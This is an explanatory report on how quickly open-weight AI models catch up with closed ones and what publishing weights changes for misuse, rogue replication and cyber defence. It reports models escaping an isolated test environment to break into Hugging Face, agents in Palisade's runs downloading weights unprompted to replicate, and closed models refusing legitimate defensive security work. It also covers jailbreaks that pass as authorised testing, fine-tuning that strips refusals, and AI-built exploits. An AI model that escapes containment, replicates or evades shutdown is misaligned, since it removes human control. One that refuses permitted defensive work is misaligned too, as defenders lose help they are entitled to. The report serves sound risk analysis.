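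Open-weight developers also publish their own methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists more than a dozen from DeepSeek and Moonshot. One is a fine-grained "mixture of experts", in which DeepSeek-V3 sends each word fragment through a shared block of weights and eight of 256 specialised blocks. The model can therefore store a lot while using only a small share of its weights at each step, which makes it cheaper to train. But closed developers read these papers too, so publishing helps the leaders as well as the followers.

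Researchers measure this progress by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. Estimates vary widely:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* settles on about twentyfold for models catching up with an earlier leader, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.
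- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much slower fall in small experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, better public data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better public model designs by 3.7. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

The twentyfold estimate relies on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which took unusually large amounts of compute to train, given their ability, so later models could easily match them with less. Patel and Han's figure leaves out post-training and any method that is secret or works only at large scale. Sixfold seems a reasonable middle figure, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

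On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave new evidence on how much methods matter. Co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, while calling compute an important foundation for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes post-training. A reply there points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

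Matching a Claude model may take less compute than people thought, since a training run of 10²⁶ operations is only about 17 times the size of Kimi K2.5's. But if Anthropic leads because of its algorithms, a follower has to discover them, and more chips alone won't close the gap. Anthropic has not said which algorithms made the difference or how much each contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

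### How long should catching up take?

A simple calculation shows how compute and cheaper training combine. Suppose a leader has just trained a model with *C* operations and a follower can afford a tenth of that. If the compute needed for the leader's present level falls sixfold a year, it will be *C*/6ᵗ after *t* years. The follower catches up when this equals *C*/10, so

*t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

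If the follower's own compute also triples every year, it catches up when 3ᵗ × *C*/10 = *C*/6ᵗ. Then 18ᵗ = 10, and

*t* = log 10 / log 18 ≈ 0.80 years, or just under ten months.

The tenfold and threefold figures are only illustrative. The table shows the results for other values, including MIRI's estimate and Parrack's ratio for individual companies.

| Leader's compute advantage | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly growth in follower's compute | Months to catch up |
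|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6-fold | none | 15 |
| 10 times | 6-fold | 3-fold | 10 |
| 10 times | 20-fold | 3-fold | 7 |
| 3.5 times | 6-fold | 3-fold | 5 |

Most measured lags in 2026 were four to eight months, shorter than those in the first two rows. The leaders' compute advantage may be smaller than tenfold, or catching up may take less compute than the sixfold estimate implies. Delayed releases could also account for the difference, because the calculation starts when the leader finishes training its model, while measured lags start when the model is released. If the leader holds its model back for 114 days, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate Anthropic did between Mythos and Fable, a true lag of just under ten months would be measured as about six. Any of these explanations would be enough alone, so we can't tell from the length of the lag which is right.

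The calculation also assumes that the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does. If it learned each one six months late, catching up would take about 13 months instead of 10. Secrecy could therefore add several months to the lag even if nobody's compute changed.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers distilling American models against the owners' terms.

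In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, including Alibaba, which had allegedly collected 151 million exchanges in a single campaign (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made similar allegations against Moonshot that month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

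These amounts are large enough to be useful. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch calculates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude if it had 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

The benefit is harder to measure. Some skills transferred much better than others to the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. One with 7 billion weights scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. In the illustrative calculation, a threefold saving would cut the time to catch up from ten months to five.

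Lambert disagrees that distillation is a major factor. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires practice environments and the infrastructure to run them, which a developer can't copy from another model's answers. Lambert accepts that distillation helps, and mentions that Chinese developers could use simple methods at scale to extract a closed model's hidden reasoning.

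Kimi K3 has been the most disputed case. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released it on 9 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left only five weeks to collect outputs from the public model and train on them. That is enough time to improve post-training but not to build a model of that size. Moonshot could have trained on outputs from older Claude models for longer.

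The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on Claude's answers, would explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little about advanced hacking. This is plausible, but a model trained less on hacking would show the same pattern. A month later, GLM-5.3 did far better at building exploits after extensive security training, so open-weight developers evidently have other ways to teach their models the skill.

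Most of the specific accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and the supporting records are private. Counts of exchanges measure how much data a developer collected, not how much its model improved. Training the same model with and without the data would be a stronger test. Without that test, it would still be informative if Chinese models fell further behind after closed developers blocked most of the collection.

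### More post-training

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of catching up without a new base model. Z.ai extended GLM-5.2's post-training with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute, and released the result about two months later. GLM-5.3 has just over a quarter as many weights as Kimi K3 but beat it on many benchmarks.

Developers can also buy practice environments. Lambert reports that American data companies sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same environments as their American competitors. Nobody outside this trade knows its size. If it is large, developers who are behind can buy part of what the leaders know about training agents.

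Post-training can also make a model look more broadly capable than it is. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best closed models, partly because Z.ai can concentrate on a few valuable uses while OpenAI and Anthropic serve many kinds of customers. GLM-5.3 handles only text, for example. Developers also tend to buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining loss would miss this kind of progress. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would have the same loss despite their very different abilities.

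### Forecasts

Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case that the gap is closing. They think the gap widens when a leading company makes a research advance, then narrows as others work out what it did and copy it. If the time needed to catch up kept halving, open-weight models would match the first model of the next era in two or three months. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East, "I do think the moat is shrinking."

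Epoch was more cautious in April. It expected the gap between American and Chinese models to narrow little over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. It was much less certain about what would happen after that. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Lambert expects closed models to pull clearly ahead, though he is surprised they haven't already, given their advantage in compute. Besides funding, his main reason is data from real use. Companies whose agents do people's daily work can learn from what goes wrong, and open-weight developers have fewer such users. In August he noted that fast releases might offset this, since Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

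AI systems that speed up AI research could widen the gap much faster. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic that the company has already reached that threshold. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a much smaller overall speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.2 times.

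If closed developers did move twice as fast while open-weight developers kept their old pace, a six-month lag would grow to a year within eighteen months. This is probably too pessimistic about open-weight developers, who can use AI in their own research and would still learn from closed models. But they would be using weaker models on fewer chips, so they would probably fall somewhat further behind.

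A single release is poor evidence of whether the lead will last. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was more than ten points ahead of GLM-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, but a month later Kimi K3 cut the gap to five points. Epoch has found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, so a change of two or three months in that lag is not unusual.

The next major research advance would be a better test of whether the lead will last. If open-weight models matched that advance within three months, including on non-public tests of long tasks, the case for convergence would be much stronger. If they took a year, the leaders would seem to have learned to protect their methods or to have more compute than others could match. Lambert's funding forecast is also fairly easy to check, because it implies that the progress of Chinese open-weight models should be visibly slowing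 by autumn 2027.

Closed developers' unreleased models make all of this harder to judge. Anthropic's December charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Open-weight developers could therefore catch up with every publicly available model while falling further behind the ones closed developers use for their own research.

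## What does publishing the weights change besides capability?

Publishing a model's weights ends its developer's control over who uses it and how. Anyone can then run the model without filters, retrain it, and keep it running when the developer wants it stopped. A weaker open-weight model can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger closed one. But an agent that runs its own weights still needs suitable hardware and has to avoid detection.

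### Why a weaker model can be the riskier one

"The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," said Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Risk depends on how much help a criminal can actually get from a model. On AISI's 32-step network attack, the best closed model finished seven runs in ten and Kimi K3 finished one. But a member of the public using the closed model would also have to get past the developer's filters and monitoring. If those stop more than six attacks in seven, a criminal is more likely to succeed with Kimi K3.

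The filters have many chances to catch a long attack. If they had a 6% chance of catching the agent at each of the 32 steps, independently of the other steps, only about 14% of attacks (0.94³²) would get through.

In practice the chances at each step aren't independent, because a disguise that works at one step will often work at the next. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. A closed model is safer only to the extent that its developer's safeguards work, and safeguards vary a lot between companies.

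A developer that learns of a jailbreak in its closed model can fix it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the jailbreak keeps working on every copy people have already downloaded. The model can also become more dangerous after release as other people build better harnesses for it, train it further or get cheaper hardware, and the developer can't fully test for these changes beforehand.

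### What an agent needs to keep going

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent needs weights, computers, money and a way to persist, much the same list as in AISI's *RepliBench*. A criminal who launches one on purpose can supply the first three, while an agent acting by itself has to find all four.

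Publication makes the biggest difference to how an agent gets the weights, because an agent built on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal them or even copy them from one machine to the next. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out unprompted that the model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. Opus 4.6, a closed model, did this most often. It was installing a Qwen model, which shows that an agent built on a closed model can also spread a model whose weights are published.

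An agent that runs its own weights has a harder time finding computers it can use, because it needs powerful chips wherever it goes. If it used a closed model through an API instead, the developer's servers would do the heavy computing and the agent's own software could run on almost any machine.

The agent also has to pay for those chips or steal time on them. Air and colleagues put the rent at $1–2 an hour for the single chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs, and $5–8 for the two that Qwen3.5-122B needs. An agent running the smaller model would have to earn about $700 to $1,500 a month to cover its rent, and twice that to support a second copy. Publishing the weights removes the developer's charges but doesn't help an agent earn money. An agent that breaks into servers pays no rent, but the owners may notice it.

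The other large change is that an agent becomes harder to shut down. The developer of a closed model can stop every copy of an agent by closing the accounts it uses. People can open fraudulent accounts to get around a ban, but the developer can keep looking for them. Copies that run their own weights don't depend on any AI company's server, so people have to find and stop each one. A cloud company can still switch off a machine it rents out, and the owner of a hacked server can wipe it, once they know what is running there.

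### Hardware and detection

Open-weight models differ enormously in the hardware they need. The table compares Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, with Qwen3.6-27B. It assumes each weight is rounded to four bits (half a byte), which may reduce the model's ability somewhat, and excludes the extra memory a model needs while running. The rental figures for Kimi K3 scale up Air and colleagues' price for two chips.

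| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1,400 gigabytes | 13.5 gigabytes |
| Data-centre chips needed (80 gigabytes each) | at least 18 | 1 |
| Rent per hour | at least $45–72 | $1–2 |
| Time to copy at one gigabit per second | about 3 hours | about 2 minutes |

A well-funded criminal group could rent enough chips to run Kimi K3. This would be much harder for a self-spreading agent, which would need a similar cluster for every copy. Qwen3.6-27B is also small enough to run on a high-end gaming card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the price of such a card at about $2,000, compared with at least $25,000 for one H100, a common data-centre chip. At the H100 price, the 18 chips for Kimi K3 would cost at least $450,000.

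Small models improve quickly too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights released in July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before.

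If that delay still holds, a model with the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview should run on a gaming card sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. Epoch warns that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The delay is probably even longer for long autonomous tasks, where open-weight models in general do worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

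An agent that breaks into machines also has few suitable targets. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have the right chips, though the number is growing.

A spreading agent leaves traces, such as large file transfers, unusual chip use and scans of the network. But most machines with suitable chips are used for AI work, so large model files and heavy chip use look normal on them. Palisade's agents also moved the files in several different ways and set up each copy differently, which makes it harder to write a rule that detects them all.

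### Which safeguards survive publication?

System-level safeguards, such as filters, aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get them. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, and Mistral has released a small open-weight model, Shieldstral, for this purpose. But a criminal running the model can leave the filters out.

Model-level safeguards come with the weights, but people who download the weights can often remove those safeguards easily. CAISI therefore describes its refusal tests, which measure how much help a person can get from prompts alone, as a lower bound on misuse.

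Even by that measure, GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build exploits as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

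According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking and sensitive biology task, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. The two results on hacking are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users state bad intentions. An attacker who describes the work as ordinary security testing would then get few refusals.

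AISI similarly found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

Z.ai did more to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it can't control how people modify or use the model after release. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The GLM-5.3 results are consistent with what AISI and CAISI found for the earlier model.

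Refusals can also block defensive work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models' safeguards had blocked its requests. Requests to investigate an attack can closely resemble requests to prepare one, and a filter that checks only the request may not be able to distinguish them.

Publishing a model's weights puts at risk the safeguards that protect other people from the user, while users have reason to keep the ones that protect themselves. For example, a company that uses GLM-5.2 to read its email would want the model to keep resisting hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document to make an agent work for them. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

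### Filtering the training data

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Most earlier attempts changed the model after its main training, and further training usually undid them within a few hundred steps. A likely reason is that these methods suppress what the model has learned without removing it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They used questions about biology that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

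1. A program searched every training document for terms from a list of biology vocabulary. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small language model trained to recognise the unwanted topics read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged. A milder version used the second stage during the last part of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering model used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

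Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full dataset. The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge, but did no better than guessing on the harder of two test formats for the dangerous topics.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier methods had lasted.

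The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering against ordinary questions, but further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. It was better than filtering at stopping the model from using dangerous information in the prompt. A filtered model could answer the questions if given the relevant passage, for example by a web search. Combining the two methods helped against several attacks, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

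The resistance is impressive compared with earlier work but modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at the prices Air and colleagues give for a similar pair. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle would be getting good training data, since the biology dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. They also studied only small, weak models and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions.

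Filtering probably has to be thorough to work. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Half of a large collection may still contain most of the important facts.

In July 2026, AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what remains unsolved.

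### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker could then do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

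The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields.

- **Biology.** They trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the others. On outside tests it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model.
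- **Hacking.** They trained it on 264 security puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five small simulated networks, every version scored zero without hints, and so did o3.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model was already about as good. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

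This is a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, but it has gaps. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But their training data was limited and their harness simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from the threshold and thought further training was unlikely to change that.

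The hacking result may not hold today, because post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Z.ai presumably had far more practice tasks than the 264 in OpenAI's test, and it started from a stronger model. A state might be able to match Z.ai's resources, though few criminals could.

### Would any of this work for autonomy?

Filtering training data seems much less promising for autonomy than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the data. They suggest that general tendencies don't depend on particular documents in the same way, and point to experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They didn't test hacking or autonomous work.

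Autonomy requires skills that appear throughout the training data. Much of replication is routine system administration, and a developer that made its model bad at that work would lose customers.

Most of the failures in OpenAI's hacking test had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. This helps to explain why specialised training added so little in 2025. It also means that a developer who fixes these faults for ordinary customers will improve the model's hacking, even without training it to attack anything.

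Some parts of hacking are specialised, such as exploit building, where Kimi K3 was much weaker than its general ability would suggest. A developer could leave those parts out of training. But an agent with web access can look up techniques it never learned, and someone else can add the missing training later. How long the safeguard lasts would then depend on what that training requires. Judging by GLM-5.3, a well-equipped company can do it in about two months.

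Worst-case testing is easier to extend to autonomy because it doesn't require separating dangerous skills from useful ones. A developer could train a model to replicate itself and test it against targets like Palisade's, with real defences added. The result would still go out of date as harnesses and training methods improved, and if it turned out to be wrong, the developer could not withdraw the published weights.

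Training an open-weight model not to copy itself or resist shutdown is still worthwhile. People who download the model can retrain it to remove that training, but most have no reason to. The training offers some protection against an unmodified agent getting out of control by accident. Filters on the developer's servers can't provide that protection once the model is running somewhere else.

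## How much time does the gap give defenders?

For hacking, the gap has given defenders about four to seven months in which only closed models have the newest abilities. A few well-resourced software makers have used that time to fix hundreds of flaws. But that is too short for organisations that need a year to secure their systems, and many defenders can't use the strongest closed models for that whole period.

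### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and run it without filters or monitoring.

Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by *L* months, and an organisation needs *D* months to secure its systems, starting on the day the closed model comes out. Attackers with an open-weight model can exploit the remaining weaknesses for *D* − *L* months. If *D* is twelve months, an illustrative figure, a lag of seven months leaves five months of exposure and a lag of four leaves eight. If the developer gives defenders access *E* months before release, the exposure falls to *D* − *L* − *E*. Two months of early access would reduce the exposure in these two cases to three and six months.

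Most organisations had less time than this in 2026, because the published lags often start from a date when few people could use the closed model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability to build exploits, in late August, so the selected defenders had between four and five months. Others had to wait for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights were published. Fable 5's filters also blocked advanced hacking requests.

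Governments can interrupt access too. In June, the US government used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's hacking safeguards, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Roughly 100 vetted American organisations regained Mythos 5 after about two weeks, according to SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*. Fable 5 stayed offline for longer.

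The formula assumes that an organisation prepares only once, but closed models keep improving. On any given day, attackers can download open models that match the closed models of *L* months ago, while defenders have finished preparing for the closed models of *D* months ago. If *D* stays larger than *L*, defenders never catch up. In practice, their earlier work still helps with newer threats, since a measure such as requiring a second proof of identity at login helps against many kinds of attack.

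Attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Such abuse can happen while defenders are still preparing, but developers can watch for it during that time.

### How quickly do people install fixes?

The time an organisation needs depends heavily on what it runs. Browsers update themselves, but Mozilla normally keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Updates for routers and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to arrive (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026).

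Companies often have good reasons to delay installing security updates. Security teams may need to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require taking a service offline. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet repaired.

Attackers can be much faster. Digital Today gives two examples from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. Attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Two cases can't establish a typical time, but a company that installs updates once a month would have been too late for both.

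### What early access achieved

Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, Project Glasswing, is the largest known attempt to use the preparation time. Just Security reports that the programme began with 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

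Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That number comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Finding a flaw protects users only after a developer has written a fix and they have installed it.

Firefox offers better evidence because Mozilla also counted its repairs. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla attributes the increase both to the stronger model and to its own better methods for directing models and filtering out false reports.

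Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the reasoning. A defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one and can spend months of expert work looking for it. If finding flaws takes little effort, defenders can look everywhere, and attackers gain less from a long search. Mozilla also saw no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that the number of flaws may be finite.

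Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. That condition mattered for Firefox itself within six months.

### Epoch's Firefox study

Because Firefox is open source, Mozilla's security fixes appear in its public code before users receive them in an update. Mozilla describes them there as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaw. An attacker who recognises a security fix can work out what it repairs and attack people still running the old version. Security researchers call the time between the fix appearing in the code and users receiving it the patch gap.

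In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their co-authors at Epoch AI (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, then left it to choose the flaws and build the attack, with a limit of 48 hours. The attack had to be a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with no action from the visitor beyond opening the page.

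GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took about 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

The six successes are not fully independent because they cover three major versions of Firefox and one minor update to each. Against the most recent versions, the attack also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered in every attempt. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome in the same way without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

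The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker wouldn't need all of that, but a first attack would probably cost well over $1,000.

A closed model had shown a similar ability a few months earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The tests differ too much to measure the lag exactly, but software makers had less than five months between the two findings.

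Defenders can spend the months before a capable open-weight model arrives removing old flaws, but Epoch's result suggests that once it arrives, they will have only days to get each new fix to users before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a fix becomes public a full week before its update, and an attacker needs between half a day and two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five to six and a half days, plus however long they take to install the update. For a device that receives updates every two months, the exposure could last eight weeks.

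Finding more flaws can even make this worse for a while, because each fix to public code can also show attackers where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, shorten the delay between publishing a fix and releasing it to users, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Developers can do most of this without AI, but they need to change their release process before the open-weight model comes out.

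### The attacks on Taiwan and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli security company, found the attackers' working files and published its analysis in August. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming any state.

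Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous". The agents could correct their mistakes and look up new techniques during the operation, but people had put considerable work into building and tuning the system, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

The evidence doesn't establish that the attack used open-weight models, though some reports say it did. The open-source parts, Hermes and OpenClaw, are harnesses that can run either open-weight or closed-weight models. TechRadar points out that Dream didn't identify the model, and that Dream's report is inconsistent about whether the attackers installed backdoors. Dream says the attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the work as authorised testing, which people do with closed models too.

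A clearer case is a campaign investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker's main tool was a DeepSeek model running in Hermes. The model chose targets, assessed their weaknesses and wrote code.

In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through the company's data-processing system, carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend and stole internal credentials. When the security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 log records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

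OpenAI announced on 21 July that closed models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A lag between public releases gives defenders no time to prepare for this kind of accident.

The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help a team with security work. Developers of closed models can partly solve this by approving defenders in advance and giving them models that refuse less. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. But a company that hasn't applied before an attack is unlikely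 to get approval during one.

### Do open models favour attack or defence?

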